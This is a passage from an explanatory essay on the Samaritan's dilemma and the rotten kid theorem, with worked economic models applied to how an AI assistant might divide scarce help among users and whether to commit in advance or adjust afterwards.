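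Barczyk and Kredler call such a gift a "shot to autarky" and prove that such gifts must occur under fairly weak conditions. These gifts also occur when the parent can save and when the child's income is uncertain. Earlier researchers missed them because they assumed that small changes in wealth always lead to small changes in behaviour, but the child's savings can jump. In Barczyk and Kredler's numerical comparison, fewer families are caught in the Samaritan's dilemma under the corrected method.

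A shot to autarky, a gift that leaves both people independent for good, works in the example because there is no third year. *A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers* (Barczyk and Kredler, 2011) describes two people who care about each other and live forever, neither of whom can commit to future behaviour. If they care about each other less than about themselves, the Prodigal-Son Dilemma described earlier rules out such a gift.

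Barczyk and Kredler find two other patterns. In one, the poorer person receives growing gifts until the two are about equally rich. From then on, they effectively pool their wealth and both spend too fast, even though each legally owns a separate share. The other pattern, which Barczyk and Kredler consider more realistic, exists only when there is some uncertainty. The richer person gives nothing until the poorer one has run out of money, because someone with no savings can't spend more than the donor gives them. The prospect of help distorts both people's saving long before any money is given.

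Lagerlöf (1999) shows that even slight uncertainty can support an equilibrium that is very close to efficient. It can also support one in which the recipient saves too much. These models share the basic incentive to be needy, but the damage it does varies among them.

### Removing the donor's own appetite

The aunt and the parent could spend their money on themselves instead. A pure assistant has no such use for its resources, which may remove the dilemma, depending on how many people the assistant serves.

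*Governmental Transfers and Altruistic Private Transfers* (Glazer and Kondo, 2012) comes closest to this question. It studies a donor with two selfish recipients, such as a mother with two adult children. Suppose the mother will give away $10,000 in total and wants to leave both children equally well off. If one child saves less, the mother gives that child more and the other less. Both children therefore have a reason to save little, which the paper describes as a "race to the bottom".

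In their full model, if the mother values each child's welfare as much as her own and everyone counts the second period twice as much as the first, the formulas imply that each child saves a quarter of their wealth. Each would save two thirds if they expected no gift.

Glazer and Kondo cite a finding that parents are more likely to give to a child who earns less and works fewer hours than their siblings. This fits their model, but the same pattern would appear if parents simply helped whichever child had fallen on hard times.

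The mother in their model still spends money on herself. The next example, which doesn't come from the literature, removes that too. An assistant has one unit of help to divide between Ada and Ben and no other use for it. Each of them produces an amount x through their own effort, receives help h, and gets a payoff of

ln(x + h) − x²/2.

**If the assistant helps after they work**, it can no longer change how much effort they have made. To maximise the sum of their payoffs, it divides the help so that both end up with the same total, (1 + x_A + x_B)/2. If Ada produces one more unit, her total rises by only half a unit. She gets half a unit less help, and Ben gets half a unit more. She therefore maximises

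ln((1 + x_A + x_B)/2) − x_A²/2,

which gives x_A = 1/(1 + x_A + x_B). Ben does the same, so their efforts are equal and satisfy 2x² + x − 1 = 0. The solution is x = 0.50. Each ends up with a total of 1 and a payoff of −0.125.

**If the assistant gives each of them half a unit beforehand** and doesn't adjust the amounts later, Ada keeps everything she produces. She maximises ln(x + ½) − x²/2, which gives x = 1/(x + ½), or x² + x/2 − 1 = 0. So x = 0.78, and her payoff is −0.057.

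This is also the first best. If the assistant controlled their efforts, it would give both the same total T and have each work until the cost of a little more effort, x, equalled the value of a little more output, 1/T. With half a unit of help each, that is the condition Ada and Ben satisfy on their own. Compared with this outcome, helping afterwards leaves both as badly off as if they had lost about 7% of their totals. (The negative payoffs have no special meaning, since adding the same number to all of them would change nothing.)

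Ada and Ben each have a reason to work less if the other doesn't. Suppose Ben's effort is 0.78 and the assistant will even things out afterwards. Ada's best effort is then 0.45, which raises her payoff from −0.057 to 0.008. By exploiting the assistant in this way, she lowers Ben's payoff to −0.196 and also lowers the sum of their payoffs. But Ben can make the same calculation, and once both have adjusted, both are worse off than under fixed shares.

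### One person, or many

Suppose Ada has the assistant's whole unit of help to herself. She chooses her effort x to maximise ln(x + 1) − x²/2, so x = 1/(x + 1), which gives an effort of about 0.62. Without help, her effort would be 1.0.

She works less because she needs the output less, just as people with dishwashers spend less time washing up. She keeps everything she produces, and the assistant would choose the same effort for her if it could. A fall in effort is therefore not enough to show that someone is exploiting an assistant. One also has to know whether the person would have worked more if the amount of help had been fixed.

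With n people, keep the help at half a unit per person. If the assistant helps afterwards, everyone ends up with

(n/2 + the sum of all outputs)/n.

An extra unit from Ada raises this by 1/n, and the other n − 1 people receive the rest through the assistant. Setting her marginal gain equal to her marginal cost gives x = 1/(n/2 + nx), or x(x + ½) = 1/n.

| People sharing | Share of extra output each keeps | Effort | Payoff |
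|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0.78 | −0.057 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.26 | −0.306 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.15 | −0.438 |

With fixed equal shares, effort would be 0.78 and the payoff −0.057 in every row. The pattern in the table holds only up to 14 people. With 15, the payoff from sharing would fall just below −0.5, the payoff a person can get by working 1.0 and taking no help. The assistant can't confiscate what people produce, so someone would drop out.

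The assistant is equally kind in every row of the table and never keeps anything for itself. The dilemma appears once helping one person leaves less help for another. In the economists' models, the donor also competes for the money. If a parent with logarithmic utility values a child's welfare as much as her own, the child keeps half of any extra earnings, just as Ada does when she shares with Ben.

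A pure assistant can therefore create a Samaritan's dilemma when its help is scarce, even though it wants nothing for itself. A household robot's help is scarce if it has only ten free hours a week. A chatbot's help isn't scarce if it can answer Ada's question without making Ben wait, though it may become scarce when too many people use it at once. When help is plentiful, one person's choice to do less doesn't reduce the help others get.

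### When evening things out is worth it

Fixed shares look clearly better in the example only because Ada and Ben fully control what they produce. Suppose that after they work, a coin toss decides which of them loses everything they made. With fixed shares, they each work 0.50 and have an expected payoff of −0.472. If the assistant helps afterwards, they each work only 0.37, but their expected payoff is higher, at −0.448, because the assistant protects whoever is unlucky. An assistant that can't tell bad luck from low effort has to weigh this protection against the incentive to slack.

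The assistant also has to stick to the fixed shares. If Ada has produced very little by Friday, an assistant that cares equally about her and Ben will want to give her some of his share, whatever it announced on Monday. She can work this out in advance, as the student with no alarm clock did.

People can also have an incentive to do too much if help complements effort, as the tractor did. Suppose Ada and Ben share a tutor, and an hour of tutoring does more good for a student who has prepared. Let each student's payoff be x√h − x²/2, where x is preparation and h is the student's share of one unit of tutoring. If the tutor fixes equal shares in advance, each student prepares 0.71 and gets a payoff of 0.25. If the tutor decides after they prepare, the better-prepared student gets more time, so they compete for it. Each prepares 1.06, but they still get equal shares, and their payoffs fall to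 0.19. The tutor would prefer them both to prepare less.

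## When helping afterwards makes selfish people behave well: the rotten kid theorem

When an assistant evens things out after Ada and Ben have worked, both of them work less. In *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974), the economist Gary Becker argued that the same habit can make selfish people treat each other well. He described a family whose head cares enough about all the other members to give money to each of them. His conclusion, known as the rotten kid theorem, was that every member will then try to maximise the family's total income, even a child who cares about nobody else.

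Suppose a brother and sister each own 10 euros' worth of money and belongings. Their parent has another 10 euros to give away and wants them to end up with equal amounts, so she gives each child 5 and they both have 15. If the brother sold his sister's bicycle, which is worth 5 euros to her, for 3, he would have 13 and she would have the equivalent of 5. The parent would then give him 1 and his sister 9. Both would end up with 14 instead of 15, so he leaves the bicycle alone.

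By the same arithmetic, the brother can gain by being kind. If he gave up 3 euros to earn his sister 5, the parent would give him 9 and her 1, and both would end up with 16 instead of 15. If he took 3 euros from his sister, he would gain nothing, because the parent would bring them both back to 15.

The parent looks only at what each child has and gives more to the one with less, so she isn't punishing anyone and doesn't need to know who sold the bicycle. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, distinguishes stable kindness towards someone from emotions that respond to friendly or unfriendly acts, and argues that either can lead a selfish person to cooperate, within limits. The theorem relies on stable kindness, so it can work even for altruists who can't bring themselves to punish a betrayal.

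She does need to see what each child has. If the brother sold the bicycle and hid the 3 euros, she would think he had 10 and his sister 5. She would give him 2.50 and his sister 7.50, and he would really end up with 15.50, more than he gets by behaving.

The parent also needs enough to give. If she has only 2 euros, the brother ends up with 11 by behaving. If he sells the bicycle, he keeps 13, and his sister has only 7 even after the parent gives her both euros, so he sells it. The parent needs more than 6 euros to make behaving worthwhile for him. With 7, she still couldn't close the whole gap after a sale, but he would end up with 13.50 by behaving and only 13 by selling. An assistant with ten free hours on Monday may have two left by Friday, and it would then have less influence over how people treat each other.

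As evidence that givers do adjust, Becker cites a study of American charitable giving between 1929 and 1966, which found that people gave less when recipients' incomes rose. But the theorem holds only if givers respond more strongly than this, making up so much of a loss that whoever caused it ends up worse off.

### Having the last word

Dijkstra notes that Becker didn't discuss who moves first. Hirshleifer (1977), in *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism*, was the first to point out that the parent must move after the children. His example was King Lear, who divides his kingdom between two of his daughters while he is still alive. Afterwards they have nothing more to gain by treating him well.

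The siblings' parent would have the same problem if she gave each child 5 euros on Monday. The brother could sell the bicycle on Tuesday, and he would then have 18 euros and his sister 10. The parent couldn't respond because she would have nothing left to give.

Becker suggested that parents may hold back much of what they intend to give until they die, so that their children have a reason to spend money as the parents would like. He thought this might explain why inheritance taxes had apparently led few parents to switch to gifts during their lifetimes.

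Unlike the father with the newspaper, a parent who acts last doesn't have to make threats. She evens things out because she wants to at the time, and the children can predict this without trusting her.

### Why it fails for the nephew

*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) gives a short general argument. The family's total income depends on what everyone does, and the parent decides how to divide it after the children have acted. If each child's share is larger whenever the total is larger, every child wants the total to be as large as possible. The shares needn't be equal, but if the parent always gave any extra money to the sister, the brother would have no reason to raise the total.

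This argument may not apply to the nephew who lives off his aunt. The two of them would have more money between them if he worked more, but he also cares about his free time, which his aunt can't redistribute.

Bergstrom had worked out in 1989, in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, what the theorem requires. Once everyone has acted, a gift must transfer welfare between people at a fixed rate, and nobody's actions may change that rate. Economists call this *conditional transferable utility*, where "conditional" means that the actions are taken as given. Bergstrom showed that each child's payoff must then have the form

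uᵢ = A(a) xᵢ + Bᵢ(a),

where xᵢ is the money child i has after the parent's gift. A is what a euro is worth, and must be the same for everyone. Bᵢ covers everything else that the actions do to child i. Adding up the payoffs gives

A(a) m(a) + the sum of all Bᵢ(a).

The parent can divide this total however she likes by moving money around, as long as she has enough to give. If each child's payoff rises with the total, all the children want to maximise the total.

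The harm doesn't have to be financial. Suppose the brother wants to play the drums, which is worth 3 euros to him and bothers his sister as much as losing 5. If he plays, the parent gives him 1 and his sister 9, and both end up with a payoff of 14, as they did with the bicycle. The theorem also holds when an action changes what money is worth, provided it does so equally for everyone, as when the whole family moves to a cheaper town.

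The nephew's payoff, ln(x + y) − x²/2 in the earlier example, doesn't have this form. At the margin, raising it by one unit costs his aunt x + y, the total of his earnings and her gift. If he earns less, raising his welfare costs her less, so she chooses a higher level of it. The brother can't do this, because raising his welfare by one euro's worth always costs the parent one euro.

Valuing leisure doesn't always break the theorem. When Ada and Ben shared an assistant, each had a payoff of ln(x + h) − x²/2, where x was output and h was help. Suppose their payoffs are instead

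ln(x + h − x²/2).

Now the strain of working increases a person's need for help, just as low output does. An assistant that maximises the sum of their payoffs will equalise x + h − x²/2, so it compensates them for their effort too. Each person then gets half of the total, which is largest when both choose x = 1. This is also what the assistant would choose for them.

Gugl and Leroux (2015), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*, prove a general result that covers this case. It allows extra money to become less valuable as people get richer, which Bergstrom's formula rules out, but it requires the altruist to treat people's welfare as substitutes. Roughly, if helping one person starts to take more resources, she must be willing to make up for it by helping the others more. An assistant that adds up welfare across people usually meets this requirement.

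An assistant may find this hard to put into practice. It can probably see that Ada finished four reports and Ben two, but it would also have to know how tiring the work was for each of them. If it evens out only what they have produced, it gives them the same incentives as the nephew.

Bergstrom lists other cases where the theorem fails. One is the choice of how much to save, as with the child who overspent in the first year in order to need help in the second. He also cites Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak, who found dramatic failures when families make all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to move or have a child.

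### A test for each order of moves

Buchanan's problem seems to be a reason to give first, and Becker's theorem a reason to give last. Dijkstra used a model with one altruist and any number of selfish people to work out when each is right. In this model, pⱼ is how much of her own payoff the altruist must give up to raise person j's payoff by one unit.

**If the altruist moves first**, she reaches her first best exactly when each person's action affects, at the margin, only that person. In symbols, the condition for person i's action xᵢ is

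∂U₀/∂xᵢ + the sum over everyone else of pⱼ ∂Uⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0,

where U₀ is the altruist's own payoff. Dijkstra originally required each of these effects to be zero. The published version also allows harms and benefits to other people to cancel out, once each is multiplied by its price. The reason is the same as for the aunt who gave first.

**If the altruist moves last**, she reaches her first best exactly when nobody can change any of the prices:

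dpⱼ/dxᵢ = 0 for every i and j.

Everyone then agrees on what the total payoff is and wants it to be as large as possible.

"Exactly when" means that the condition guarantees the first best for every altruist, however much weight she gives each person. Where the condition fails, an altruist with particular weights might still get the first best. Both conditions apply only at the outcome the altruist wants, so an action may have large effects on others at other outcomes without violating the first condition. The nephew's case meets the condition for giving first but not the one for giving last, while the siblings' case meets only the condition for giving last.

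Dijkstra shows that when giving last fails, the outcome could be improved for at least one person without making anyone worse off. The nephew, for example, earns nothing and receives 2,000 euros from his aunt. Both would be better off if he earned 200 and she gave him 1,850. But once he had earned the 200, she would want to give only 1,800, which would leave him worse off than if he hadn't worked, because he would have the same 2,000 euros either way.

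Dijkstra's model has a single round, and everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. It also assumes that the altruist never runs out of money and never wants to take money back. The model therefore doesn't cover the parent with only 2 euros, even though her children's payoffs meet the condition for giving last.

Dijkstra also shows that Bergstrom's formula is the right condition when the altruist shares out a fixed amount and has no stake of her own, as when a pure assistant has ten hours to divide.

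Bergstrom's condition has one narrow exception. In 1999, Richard Cornes and Emilson Silva considered children who contribute to something the whole family uses, such as heating, before the parent redistributes the remaining money. They showed that if every child contributes, the family buys the amount the parent wants, even when Bergstrom's condition fails. Chiappori and Werning replied in *Comment on “Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection”* (2002) that the children will almost never all contribute.

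To see why, suppose a family has 42 euros and payoffs are logarithmic in heating and private spending. The brother gives the two equal weight, and his sister values heating half as much as he does. He wants to spend 21 euros on heating, she wants to spend 14, and a parent who maximises the sum of their payoffs wants to spend 18. The brother pays for 21 and his sister pays nothing, so the house is warmer than the parent would like. Cornes and Silva's result does hold if the children have identical tastes and the parent treats them identically.

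### When an assistant should decide

An assistant should fix its help in advance if the main risk is that people will do less for themselves, but adjust it after they act if the main risk is that they will harm each other.

Suppose Ben can leave greasy pans in the sink, which would save him one hour but take up two hours of Ada's time. If the assistant has promised each of them five hours of help, Ben gains an hour of free time by leaving the pans. If it instead waits until the end of the week and evens out their free time, they share the household's net loss of one hour equally. Each would lose half an hour, so Ben washes the pans.

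Adjusting afterwards also comes more naturally to a purely helpful assistant. Dijkstra makes a similar point about governments that maximise social welfare. They can reach the best outcome by doing whatever seems best at the time if the condition for giving last holds, but they have to commit themselves if only the condition for giving first holds. An assistant that can commit should be careful about when it does, because fixed shares would protect Ben from the consequences of leaving the pans.

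Giving everyone equal help is different from evening out how they end up. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) examines an AI planner that divides resources among people, who then choose how much to give back. If the planner gives everyone the same amount whatever they returned before, selfish people can keep their share and rely on others to give back. The siblings' parent avoids this by giving less to whoever already has more. The planner could instead give in proportion to past returns, but people who receive less can return less, so their share keeps shrinking.

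The theorem can also fail if the assistant has its own view of what people should want. Becker's result applies most directly when the head of the family gives money that the others can spend as they like. If a parent gives money only for education, the child may spend less of their own money on it. In Becker's example, the child spends a fifth of their resources on education, and that spending rises by 2% for every 1% increase in resources. For each dollar the parent earmarks, the child cuts their own education spending by 60 cents. As long as the child still spends some of their own money on education, the earmarked gift works like cash and the theorem still holds. It can fail if the gift is so large that the child would rather have less education and more cash, because the child then values the gift less than the parent does.

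Similarly, if an assistant will help Ben only with exercise he doesn't want, he won't much mind losing an hour of its help. The prospect of that loss therefore gives him little reason to wash the pans.

Often both risks are present, and neither timing achieves the first best. We can show the trade-off by extending the earlier example of Ada and Ben with their original payoffs, though this version doesn't come from the literature. Suppose each can now also do something that gains them 0.10 units of output but makes the other person lose more than that. Both do it if the assistant fixes equal shares in advance. If it evens things out afterwards, neither does, but they work only 0.50 instead of about 0.8.

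| Harm each can do to the other | Payoff with fixed shares | Payoff if evened out afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.057 | −0.125 |
| 0.15 | −0.097 | −0.125 |
| 0.30 | −0.221 | −0.125 |

Fixed shares are better until the harm exceeds the gain by about 0.085 units, or 8.5% of the help the assistant can give. Beyond that point, the damage people do to each other outweighs the effort they save by slacking.

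The assistant could do better than either policy if it knew why someone had little. It could promise each person half a unit of help and shift help from one to the other only to compensate for harm the first had done. Ada would then keep everything she produced, but if she harmed Ben by 0.30, she would lose 0.30 of her help to him. Both would work 0.78 and leave each other alone, and their payoffs would be −0.057 in every row. The assistant would need much more information than the siblings' parent had. It would have to tell whether Ben had little because Ada harmed him or because he spent the week in bed, and refuse him extra help in the second case.

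## Commitment devices that limit exploitation

People who deal with each other repeatedly can keep each other honest with threats. If one neighbour stops returning favours, the other stops doing them. A kind neighbour may carry on regardless, and Bernheim and Stark argued that this makes it hard for altruists to enforce agreements. Povey (2010), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, quotes their warning that others may see an altruist as a "softy". Povey explains that altruists are less tempted to cheat but also less willing to punish, and that some punishments hurt them less. A fine bothers an altruist less, for example, if the money goes to other people.

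Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, works out which effect wins, using a repeated game of the kind Bernheim and Stark studied. In every round, two players each choose how big a favour to do for the other. A favour of size a is worth a to the person who receives it and costs the giver c(a). Each player puts a weight α on the other's payoff and 1 − α on their own. They agree to do large favours, and if either cheats, both go back for good to the smaller favours they would do out of kindness alone. The agreement holds if

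δ ≥ (T − G) / (T − P),

where δ is how much a player values the next round compared with this one. G is the payoff in a round when both keep the agreement, T is the payoff from cheating while the other keeps it, and P is the payoff once the agreement has collapsed.

If c(a) = a⁴ and the players agree on the most efficient favour, the formulas give these results:

| | Selfish players (α = 0) | Fairly kind players (α = 0.2) |
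|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating once (T − G) | 0.157 | 0.060 |
| Loss in every later round (G − P) | 0.472 | 0.100 |
| Lowest δ at which the agreement holds | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Kindness cuts the temptation by 62% but the punishment by 79%, because kind players keep doing each other substantial favours after the agreement collapses. They therefore have to be more patient than selfish players to make the agreement work. This result depends on the cost of favours, and if c(a) = a², kindness makes cooperation easier. Nakao also cites studies of small loans to groups in nineteenth-century Ireland and modern Thailand, which suggest that borrowers with close social ties can be more likely to default.

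An altruist who can't threaten may do something wasteful instead. Bernheim and Stark argue that an altruist may take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation. In the earlier two-year example, a child with 66 overspent in the first year because the parent would have 50 in the second. Suppose the parent has 100 in all, can save, and would like to spend 50 each year. She can instead spend 52 in the first year so that she has less to give in the second. A child who sees that only 48 is left does better by saving 33 and managing alone.

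A pure assistant can't rely on threats, so it needs a *commitment device*, an arrangement made in advance that stops it from giving in or makes giving in unnecessary.

### Giving early

A helper who gives everything away at the start has nothing left to give later. This can work well when the recipient's choices affect only the recipient, which is Dijkstra's condition for moving first, but the helper may have to give too much.

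Suppose the parent has 150 and the child still has 66, with the same preferences as before. If the parent controlled both their spending, she would give the child 6, and each year she would spend 72 and the child 36. But if she gives 6 and keeps 72 for the second year, the child spends everything in the first year and she then gives another 24. She can keep the child independent by giving 17, spending 73 on herself in the first year and keeping only 60 for the second. The child then has 83 and saves half of it. Her gift is almost three times the 6 she wanted to give, but she still prefers this outcome to any in which she waits and rescues the child.

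Like the earlier, smaller gift, this one works only because there is no third year. Real families don't seem to solve the problem by making binding promises. Barczyk and Kredler cite a 2007 study in which Maurizio Mazzocco strongly rejected the assumption that household members can commit to future decisions. They also note that people who receive money from relatives are often short of cash, as one would expect if donors wait until help is needed.

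An assistant with ten hours a week to give could allocate all of them on Monday. It would then have no time for someone who neglected their chores until Friday, but it would also have none for someone who broke a leg on Thursday. A chatbot that can answer questions at any hour doesn't have this constraint, so its operator would have to impose a limit.

### Help that does its work before the crisis

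A donor can also choose a form of help that makes a later rescue less likely. *Transfers in Cash and In Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2007), a review of why governments give people goods and services instead of money, describes an argument for this from *Transfers in Kind* (Bruce and Waldman, 1991). If people know they will get benefits for as long as they are poor, they have less reason to learn a trade. They would bear the cost of learning it, but the government would get much of the reward by paying them less later.

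Suppose someone will earn 20 next year, and a donor who can't bear to see them with less than 40 will make up the difference. A course that costs 10 would raise their earnings to 35. If the donor gives them 10 in cash, they spend it on something else, because they will have 40 next year with or without the course. The donor pays 30 in total. If the donor pays for the course instead, the total is 15. The recipient no longer gets the 10 in cash, but the donor can add 12 in cash to the course and still pay 27, so both are better off than with the cash gift alone.

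The donor in this example doesn't think the recipient has bad judgement. If the donor could really refuse to help next year, the recipient would have every reason to pay for the course. Currie and Gahvari suggest that programmes such as Mexico's Progresa, which gave poor families money on certain conditions, may also be a response to the Samaritan's dilemma.

Help in kind has its own drawbacks. The donor has to know which course is worth taking, and if the recipient can sell the help, it works like cash. An assistant might explain how to fill in a tax return instead of filling it in, so that the user needs less help next year. This takes more of the user's time now, and it's a poor use of that time if the user will never file another return.

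Some crises are due to bad luck, which training can't prevent. In *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, Coate (1995) considers poor people who could insure themselves but expect rich people to rescue them if something goes wrong. Suppose a family has 100 and a one in ten chance of losing 60 of it in a fire. Full insurance costs 6. If the neighbours would bring the family back up to 80 after a fire, the first 40 of any insurance payout would only replace the neighbours' money. The family would be paying 6 for a one in ten chance of an extra 20, so it doesn't buy insurance. It may still not buy insurance if the government gives it cash, so Coate proposes that the government provide the insurance itself.

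Currie and Gahvari highlight the originality of Coate's point that even if the government could refuse to rescue uninsured people, private charities would rescue them, so people would still buy too little insurance. Similarly, if one AI assistant limits last-minute help, its users can go to another that doesn't. A company that tried to discourage neglect this way might lose customers without changing anyone's habits.

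Insurance also weakens people's reasons to take care. A family with a policy that covers every loss has less reason to check the wiring.

Lindbeck and Weibull proposed compulsory saving to deal with people who spend their money early in the hope of help later. The rule may not need to be very strict. In the example where the child has 66 and the parent has 50 each year, the child would like to save only 8 and rely on the parent. If a law requires the child to save at least 18, relying on the parent is no longer worthwhile, and the child chooses to save 33. This leaves the child slightly worse off, but a payment of 1 from the parent would make up for it, and the parent no longer has to give 11.3.

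People who have to save can't use the money for a real emergency in the meantime. Currie and Gahvari add that state pensions can reduce private saving and distort decisions about work. An assistant can't compel anyone to save, but it could offer people the option of locking up their savings. The child would have agreed to this for a payment of 1.

### Stricter helpers and blindfolded ones

A soft-hearted donor could let someone tougher decide on aid. In *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (2000), Jakob Svensson argued that donor countries might do better by giving part of their aid budget to an agency that cares less about poverty than they do. Poor countries would then have less reason to put off reforms to stay eligible for aid. In *Samaritan Agents?* (2006), Rune Jansen Hagen examined which kind of agent donors should choose.

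Putting someone less generous in charge may not help. Suppose the aunt who supports her idle nephew lets her brother control the money, and he cares about the nephew half as much as she does. The brother tops up the nephew's income to 1,000 euros a month instead of 2,000. But every euro the nephew earns still reduces the help by a euro, so the nephew still chooses to earn nothing. By the aunt's measure, the outcome is worse than if she had kept control.

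The incentive to work less depends on how strongly the agent responds to need. When Ada and Ben share an assistant that fully evens out what they have, each works 0.50, compared with 0.78 under fixed equal shares. If the assistant closed only half of the gap between them, each would work 0.65, which would recover about four fifths of the welfare lost by fully evening things out. A company could also have a friendly assistant talk to users while a simpler program decides how many hours each user gets. Users could plead with the assistant, but it couldn't change their hours.

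Published rules work differently, because they rely on reputation. Suppose an assistant has announced that it doesn't do neglected chores at the last minute, and refusing someone today would cost 10 units of welfare. If it gives in, its other users will expect the same treatment and neglect more of their own chores, which will cost 1 unit in every later week. The assistant should refuse if

δ / (1 − δ) > 10,

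so it has to value next week at more than about 91% of this week. A pure assistant has a reason to protect its reputation, because its other users would bear the loss. But they have to know whether it keeps its rule, and most conversations with assistants are private.

AI companies already publish rules about how their models behave. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, note that OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both set some rules that users can't override and let users adjust other behaviour. The fixed rules they describe mainly concern harmful behaviour. A company could publish limits on its model's generosity in the same way.

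A helper can also arrange not to find out who needs help. In *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), Jacques Crémer showed that an employer may gain from knowing less about why a worker performed badly. An employer who learns that a capable worker was unlucky will want to keep them, which makes the threat of dismissal harder to carry out than if the employer saw only the bad result.

Ignorance doesn't always produce the outcome the helper wants, because a helper who can't see what someone has done can still act on what he expects. Suppose the father with the newspaper can't tell whether his daughter has set an alarm. There are then two equilibria. In one, he expects her to set it and stays downstairs, and she sets it because she knows he won't come up. In the other, he expects her not to set it and goes up to wake her, and she doesn't bother because she knows he will.

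It would be easy to deny an assistant access to users' calendars or to-do lists. This would stop it from adjusting its help for slackers, but also for people who are ill. And it couldn't make someone who leaves greasy pans for a flatmate share the burden.

### Do governments really use these devices?

Currie and Gahvari offer only weak support for the Samaritan's dilemma as a reason for help in kind. They call it an attractive possibility and conclude that the evidence doesn't obviously contradict it. They think the leading explanations overall are paternalism and taxpayers' concern about what poor people consume. They also complain that much of the theory is written with little knowledge of real programmes, while most empirical researchers simply assume paternalism and study other questions.

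The two explanations are hard to test against each other because both predict that governments will give people more of some things than they would buy if given cash. Some programmes do this. An American scheme that gives food to mothers and young children, worth about $35 a month when the review appeared, had measurable effects on children's nutrition, while much larger cash benefits had no effect on babies' birth weight. But a government might run such a scheme because it distrusts parents' choices, because it wants healthier adults who need less help later, or both.

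Other programmes hardly restrict people. Most families who received food stamps would have spent at least that much on food anyway, so the stamps worked much like cash. Public housing is often worse than what families would choose for themselves, which suggests that governments use it to discourage people who don't need it from applying.

Much of the in-kind help in rich countries goes to elderly people. The argument about job training doesn't apply to them, but the arguments about insurance and saving could, since people who expect free care in old age have less reason to save or buy insurance for it.

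Help in kind can also recreate the problem if people lose it when they earn more. Until 1987, American mothers on welfare who earned slightly more than a set limit lost their health insurance as well as their cash benefits. This gave some of them a strong reason to work less, much like the nephew.

### What changes with software

Human donors struggle to commit because they can always change their minds, but a developer can write a rule into a program and let other people read it. Economists and computer scientists have studied what this makes possible in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Ao and Wu cite a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program. The programs can cooperate even if they meet only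 once, because each can check in advance what the other will do.

Today's assistants are harder to inspect because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of rules. A limit on help would be easier to verify in ordinary software around the model. A developer can also change the limit in the next update. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard under which AI agents publish a card listing their provider, version and abilities, but the card doesn't certify what an agent will refuse to do.

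Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, show why it can matter whether an AI's help depends on what other people do. In their model, team members work one after another. Each person sees whether the previous member made an effort, but can't tell whether that member is a person or an AI. The manager sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays people only if it does. In an all-human team, the manager pays least when anyone who sees a colleague shirk also shirks. Shirking would then spread down the line and threaten the whole project, so nobody wants to be the first to shirk.

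An AI that always works breaks this chain. Because it does its part even when others shirk, shirking does less damage and becomes more tempting, so the manager has to pay people more to prevent it. Cheng and colleagues then consider an AI that stops working if the person before it has shirked.

Suppose the project is certain to succeed if everyone works, and each person who shirks halves its chances. If effort costs 1, whether a person or an AI makes it, their formulas give the following costs for a team of three:

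| Last position | First person's pay | Second person's pay | Cost of last position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.48 |
| An AI that always works | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.33 |
| An AI that stops if the second person shirks | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 3.48 |

The manager could lower the cost of the always-working AI slightly, to 4.27, by randomly choosing whether it replaces the first or last person. The AI that can shirk is still much cheaper. In the model it never shirks, because the prospect of it shirking keeps everyone working.

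This manager wants to spend as little as possible on pay, whereas a pure assistant would also count the second person's loss when pay falls from 2.00 to 1.33. The model assumes that nobody misjudges a colleague's effort. If the second person wrongly thought the first had shirked, and so shirked too, the project would have a 50% chance of success with an AI that always works but only a 25% chance with one that copies them. Cheng and colleagues know of no existing AI system with this kind of monitoring and response built in.

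Commitment can also make exploitation worse, as Ao and Wu show in a model of people who choose AI agents to act for them. Some people are selfish, and others are *conditional cooperators*, who like to cooperate only if they expect the other side to. Nobody can see anyone else's type. Each person chooses either an unconstrained agent or a "moral" one that can only cooperate, and can see which one the other person chose. They then play a prisoner's dilemma.

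In Ao and Wu's illustration, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Mutual cooperation is worth an extra 3 to conditional cooperators, who value it for its own sake. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. At 40%, everyone cheats and gets 1.

With AI, 70% of these conditional cooperators choose the moral agent. Other conditional cooperators cooperate with it because they see that it can't cheat. The average conditional cooperator gets 1.31, leaving aside the extra value of cooperating, so the moral agent makes them better off. But selfish people get 2.12, because they can cheat anyone who has a moral agent. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards one sixth, at which point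 nobody wants a moral agent any more.

Imperfect commitment changes where this process stops. If people can only see the other side's agent 80% of the time, it stops when conditional cooperators make up about 21% of the population. If everyone can see the agents but a moral agent lets its user cheat 5% of the time, the share falls to about 16%. This small loophole makes the moral agent more attractive, so people keep using it for longer and the population becomes slightly more selfish.

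Letting people walk away after seeing the other side's agent can stop the decline. In one equilibrium, everyone, selfish or not, uses a moral agent, refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, and gets a payoff of 3. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, so this outcome isn't guaranteed.

Unlike the other devices in this section, which commit a helper to give less in some situations, the moral agent commits its user to cooperate with anyone. If an assistant that shares its help among several people promised never to refuse anyone, people could exploit it in the same way. The model's long-run prediction is less secure because it assumes that values spread according to how much their holders earn, and people may acquire values in many other ways.

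### When someone really suffers

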